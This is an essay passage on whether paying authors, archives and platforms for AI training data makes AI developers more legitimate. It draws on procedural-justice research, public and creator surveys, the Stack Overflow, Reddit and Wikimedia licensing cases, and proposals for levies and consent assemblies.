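A drug maker can plausibly argue that only some of its products use public genetic data, which is why the basis of the Cali charge is so contentious. A company that sells access to a language model can't make that argument about public text, because the whole product depends on training. A charge on its total revenue from the model is easier to defend, so the Cali Fund's empty account is stronger evidence against voluntary payment than against a compulsory levy on AI.

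## Whether sharing benefits makes AI developers more legitimate

Some supporters of paying authors or archives think payment would also make AI developers more legitimate, which can mean two things. Perceived legitimacy is whether people think a company's conduct is proper, and surveys can measure it. Normative legitimacy is whether the conduct is proper by a moral standard, whatever people think. A company can have either kind without the other. For example, the public may approve of a company that treated authors badly.

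### What makes people accept an organisation

Suchman (*Managing Legitimacy*, 1995) distinguished three kinds of perceived legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from the self-interest of the people judging, moral legitimacy from their view of what is right, and cognitive legitimacy from the organisation being easy to understand and taken for granted. Search engines had a lot of cognitive legitimacy. They copied the web for decades and few site owners objected, partly because the copying brought them visitors. Macpherson and Tumadóttir describe that bargain as content in exchange for acknowledgement and traffic, and think it has broken down.

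Payment can clearly give AI developers pragmatic legitimacy among the people who receive it. It is less clear whether payment also gives them moral legitimacy, because people judge the fairness of the process, which psychologists call procedural justice, as well as what they receive. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, many of whom had dealt with the police or courts. Their views of those authorities depended more on whether they thought they had been treated fairly than on whether the outcome had favoured them.

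An experiment that Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990 is closer to the AI case because it compared consulting people early with consulting them late. An experimenter set students a target for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the process fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. AI developers who consult contributors now are mostly asking afterwards.

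These findings suggest three rival hypotheses about paying for training data:

- **Payment helps.** People mainly resent that companies profit from free material, so sharing the money raises legitimacy even if nobody was asked.
- **Payment without a say does little.** People mainly resent not being asked, so money alone leaves the complaint standing.
- **Payment looks like reputation management.** People see it as an attempt to buy silence, and trust falls.

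The last possibility has some support outside AI. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About 51 percent said yes. When the researchers added a yearly payment, 25 percent did. The result shows that paying people can lower acceptance, though some residents may have taken the money as a sign of danger, and hosting nuclear waste differs from contributing to a dataset.

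### What surveys find

Most polls on this subject have a sponsor with an interest in the answer. RedBridge polled 1,524 Australian adults for the Australian Recording Industry Association (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training*), and YouGov polled 2,221 British adults for an academic publisher (InPublishing, *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*). Other surveys asked creators themselves, including one of 13,574 members of the British society that collects authors' fees, covered by Publishers Weekly, and one of 252 artists, reported in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025). The survey in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) had no commercial sponsor, but its sample of 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners isn't representative because Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists and social media.

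| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Australian adults (Laguilles) | Keep the rule that AI companies need permission to use creative work? | 78% keep, 9% change |
| British adults (InPublishing) | Should companies pay creators for the content they have used? | 67% yes, 9% no |
| The public (Loakman and Lin) | May companies train on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent? | 4% yes, 90% no |
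| AI practitioners (Loakman and Lin) | The same | 31% yes, 64% no |
| British authors (Publishers Weekly) | Conditions for accepting training on their work | 96% payment, 91% permission, 87% credit |
| Artists (*When Algorithms Meet Artists*) | What type of compensation would be fair? | 34% a fee or share of revenue, 22% no payment but no for-profit use, 20% would donate freely |

People clearly want both payment and permission, but the surveys don't show which matters more. The survey answers from authors come closest to ranking the two, and the gap is only five points. More of the artists would give their work away, either for any use or only for non-commercial use, than wanted any kind of fee. Only two of the 252 mentioned a tax on AI.

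The Australian poll is the best evidence against the idea that payment could replace permission. Among the third of respondents who supported AI training in Australia, 82 percent still thought creators should decide whether companies use their work. A parliamentary committee has backed payment for creators, and a large law firm is looking into a class action, but Bansal (2026) argues in *AI is learning from creators' work* that neither yet resolves the hard question of who gets asked. ARIA's chief executive has attacked the proposals because record companies would lose the power to negotiate. That objection is commercial, but most of the public seems to agree with its conclusion.

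Poll results depend a lot on the wording and the sponsor. An earlier American YouGov poll asked about training on internet data in general, and 44 percent were against it, 20 percent were in favour, and the rest took neither side. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a poll for the technology trade group CCIA under the headline that British voters back "AI-friendly copyright reform". Few of these questions bear directly on the commons, because most ask about creative or copyrighted work. Someone who thinks songwriters should be able to veto training on their songs may feel differently about training on Wikipedia articles.

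*What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (2025) surveyed 32 practitioners, six of whom had asked to have their code removed from a training collection. They stressed payment for the people who created the data. They also wanted opt-in consent, which is hard to get when a dataset draws on millions of repositories whose owners often list no contact details. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), based on 20 interviews with artists, writers and programmers, found that everyone wanted pay but not everyone wanted credit. Some doubted that consent means much when a person can't afford to refuse. That is a reasonable worry, because permission-based schemes tend to assume that a freelancer can turn down a client.

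It's unclear whether any of this affects trust in the companies. In February 2026, 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share was the same in August 2024, although AI companies signed many licensing deals in between. Most people have probably never heard of those deals. Other events may matter more. In the RedBridge poll, 68 percent of Australians trusted AI companies less after an OpenAI agent got into non-public government files.

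### The missing experiment

No published survey experiment appears to vary payment and consent separately for AI training, though researchers have tested each alone. *Generative AI and Artists* (Schweidel, 2023) found that consumers would spend more on products with AI-generated images in an artist's style if the artist was paid. They preferred a payment for each use to a flat fee for being in the training data. The study did not test whether asking the artist first mattered. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) varied consent, but nobody in its scenarios was paid. Each participant saw 30 scenarios in which an organisation reused chatbot conversations, sometimes for training, after asking the users, informing them, or telling them nothing.

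An inexpensive survey experiment could test whether paying contributors makes an AI company seem more legitimate. Researchers could describe the same company to four random groups as having asked contributors and paid them, asked but not paid, paid but not asked, or done neither. Each group would then rate how properly the company behaved. If payment does little unless contributors have a say, the ratings for "paid but not asked" should be close to those for "neither". If payment looks like reputation management, they should be lower than those for "neither".

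There is better evidence on how contributors react when nobody asks their permission to use their work for AI. In summer 2020 Unsplash, where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free, released a dataset of 25,000 images for commercial AI use. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with those whose weren't. The affected photographers left at a higher rate and uploaded less, and the variety and novelty of their uploads changed. They had already agreed to commercial use in general, so a free licence evidently didn't make AI use acceptable to all of them. Unsplash paid nobody, so the study can't show whether money would have kept them.

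### What people in the open movement think

Open Future, Creative Commons and Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights group, put the question to supporters of the commons in February and March 2024. They used Pol.is, software that lets people vote "agree", "disagree" or "unsure" on short statements, add their own statements, and see which voters cluster together. *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons* (Hong and Tarkowski, 2024) reports that 265 people cast 13,327 votes on 140 statements. Of the 231 who gave their details, 126 were activists or experts, 68 were creators and 37 worked for stewards. Of the same 231, 182 were from Europe or North America.

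The voters agreed on a lot:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| People should be able to study existing works to create new ones | 95% |
| Governments should invest in public computing resources | 88% |
| Governments should invest in training datasets run as commons | 87% |
| Creators need ways to express preferences about AI training | 83% |
| AI developers must share benefits broadly with contributors to the commons | 77% |
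| Communities should be able to authorise or refuse the use of traditional knowledge | 61% |
| The law must allow training on copyrighted works for non-commercial public purposes | 48% |

Sharing benefits had less support than public investment, which suggests that many respondents would rather have governments build things for everyone than have companies pay contributors. The low support for the last statement is more surprising, because open-access advocates have campaigned for such exceptions for years. Only 16 percent opposed it, but 34 percent were unsure. Most respondents (72 percent) rejected the idea that any restriction on sharing, even an ethical one, is against the spirit of openness.

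The software sorted the 211 most active voters into two groups. The larger, 74 percent, thought generative AI exploits creators and the commons, and supported regulation, including through copyright. The other 26 percent were more optimistic about AI and thought copyright was the wrong tool. Hong and Tarkowski had expected the split to follow people's roles, but activists, creators and stewards divided in nearly the same proportions. The split followed expertise more closely, with about half of the self-described AI experts in the smaller group, compared with a fifth of those who only understood how AI works. Experts may be more optimistic because they see benefits that others miss, or because they are more likely to earn a living from AI.

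The sample was not representative, because the organisers recruited people who already cared about the subject and few came from poorer countries. Hardly anyone returned to vote on statements added later. The statement about benefits also didn't specify who would pay, how much, or whether contributors would have to give anything up. The vote on it is therefore weak support for a levy that ends opt-outs, especially since 83 percent wanted creators to be able to express preferences.

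### When platforms took the money

In May 2024 Stack Overflow announced a deal giving OpenAI access to its questions and answers. OpenAI would credit the site in ChatGPT, but the people who had written the answers got no money and had no vote. Some deleted or defaced their best answers in protest. Moderators restored the text and suspended accounts, saying the answers were now part of the community's shared record. The company had a strong legal position, since contributors can't withdraw the open licence under which they post. The deal also seemed hypocritical to many users, because the site banned answers written with ChatGPT.

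The protest was probably small compared with the site's membership. The number of posts was already falling so fast that the protest's effect on contributions is impossible to isolate.

Before its stock market listing in 2024, Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years, with Google among the buyers. Users keep the copyright in their posts, but Reddit's terms let it license them to others, and it paid its users and volunteer moderators nothing from these deals. The money would have come to $2.78 each if Reddit had shared it equally among its roughly 73 million daily visitors, so the size of the payment is unlikely to have been what annoyed people. Daily visitors still rose to about 102 million by the end of 2024, although much of the growth came from Google's search results.

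Wikimedia's paid service for commercial users has caused arguments but no comparable revolt. When the Foundation announced it in 2021, some editors disliked selling volunteers' work and worried that big customers would gain influence over content. The Foundation responded by publishing principles that included no exclusive contracts and continued free access for everyone else. Its contracts with AI companies, which bring in a small part of its revenue, don't seem to have driven editors away. But when the Foundation planned in June 2025 to test AI-written summaries at the top of articles, editors objected so strongly that it paused the test within days. They appear to care more about control over the encyclopedia than about who funds it.

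Wikimedia's experience fits the hypothesis that having a say matters, because its editors can argue with the Foundation in public and sometimes win. But the Foundation is also a non-profit that publishes its accounts and spends the money on the site. Any of these differences from Stack Overflow could explain why Wikimedia's editors reacted more calmly, and three cases are too few to tell which ones do. The cases do count against the simple claim that payment helps. Paying a platform's owners does nothing for an AI developer's standing with the people who wrote the text, and may make them angrier by putting a price on their work.

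### What developers say they owe

AI developers mostly deny that they owe anything for training. OpenAI wrote in January 2024 that training on public internet material is fair use, and that it lets publishers opt out because that is "the right thing to do". In its 2023 comments to the US Copyright Office, Meta argued that any fair royalty would be incredibly small, because each work matters so little to the model. Single works do matter little, as the expert evidence in Meta's own case suggested, but the total royalty for all of them need not be small.

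The largest companies have lately offered publishers more control instead of money. In October 2026 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised to support a common robots.txt signal that blocks scraping for training (Moon 2026, *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*). Until then publishers had needed a separate command for each crawler (CNA 2026, *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping*). Howard Law (2026), in *AI majors promise not to steal*, welcomed the promise but noted in mid-November that only Anthropic had carried it out. The promise is also voluntary, and none of the companies offered to remove, or even acknowledge, what they had already collected.

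An opt-out may not reflect what the author wants, either. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) studies "delegated consent", in which opt-outs come from a vendor's default settings instead of a site owner's choice. If a hosting company blocks AI crawlers for all its customers, the opt-out reflects the host's choice, and a contributor to one of those sites is two steps removed from the decision.

Mistral is the main exception to the denials, since it wants a compulsory levy. Mensch gives practical reasons for one in *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*. He thinks Europe's opt-out has proved unworkable because copyrighted works keep spreading online, so developers face legal uncertainty and rightholders "correctly fear for their livelihoods". He also complains that American and Chinese competitors train at home under looser rules.

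Under his plan, Mistral would pay a predictable levy instead of risking lawsuits over training, and its foreign rivals would have to pay the levy too. Mistral's interest in the plan doesn't make the proposal insincere, and it isn't an argument against the policy. A good test would be whether Mistral would still support the levy if authors kept the right to sue over past training. If it wouldn't, the payment is closer to a settlement than to a recognition of what the company owes.

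The large developers have offered a say and Mistral has offered money, but none of them has offered both. Pasquale and Sun (2024) argued for both, proposing an opt-out for copyright owners and a levy on AI providers, distributed to owners whose work they use without a licence. The surveys suggest that this combination would be more popular than either measure alone, but developers would get less in return for the money.

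### Can payment make up for past use?

Payment after the fact can compensate people and persuade them to drop a complaint, but it can't supply the consent that was missing. Suppose a neighbour takes your ladder without asking and later puts £10 through your letterbox. The £10 may cover the inconvenience, but if you then say "that's fine", it is your answer that settles the matter.

How much missing consent matters depends on the material. For openly licensed text, the main complaint is missing credit, which money doesn't remedy. Nobody can or needs to consent on behalf of a novelist who died in 1890, so payment for using the novels can only support their upkeep. Missing consent is most serious for ordinary copyrighted pages, which make up most of the training data.

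The best objection is that governments often override consent legitimately. A state can force a farmer to sell land for a railway if the project serves the public, the farmer gets a hearing and a fair price, and a court can review the decision. A levy could work the same way for future training. But a government normally holds the hearing before it takes the land. A levy that also cancels claims over past training would reverse that order, and the experiment with the students suggests that people will find a late hearing less fair than an early one, though fairer than none. Such a law can end the lawsuits, but I doubt it can make the original copying something that authors agreed to.

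### Who could accept on contributors' behalf?

A class action is the most developed way for a few people to settle on behalf of many. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors received notice and could opt out of the settlement, which a judge had to approve. But the settlement covered only a fixed list of registered books. No such list exists for the people who wrote the pages in Common Crawl, so most of them could never receive notice.

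Other bodies have narrower authority. Reddit can license its users' posts under its terms, but it keeps the proceeds and so has a poor claim to speak for those users. The Wikimedia Foundation can accept money for the use of its servers, but only Wikipedia's editors can excuse a failure to credit their text. A collecting society represents only its members. A legislature can bind everyone within its borders, but a European levy might also settle what companies owe for code written by programmers in Nigeria, who have no vote in the European Parliament.

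*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes collective consent assemblies, in which a group deliberates on data use instead of each person consenting alone. For the commons, organisers could draw members at random from active contributors and reserve seats for each language or project, which would avoid the self-selection of the 2024 exercise. This would also give contributors a say in making the rules, as Ostrom recommended. Editors who wrote most of their articles years ago would be hard to find, but choosing at random from those who remain is still better than letting the most vocal volunteers decide.

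An assembly's agreement would mean little if it had no power to refuse. Under the proposed levies, companies could train on the commons regardless of what contributors thought of the terms, so an assembly could at most advise on the rate and who receives the money. But an assembly that set the terms of the stewards' bulk-access contracts could turn down a bad offer.
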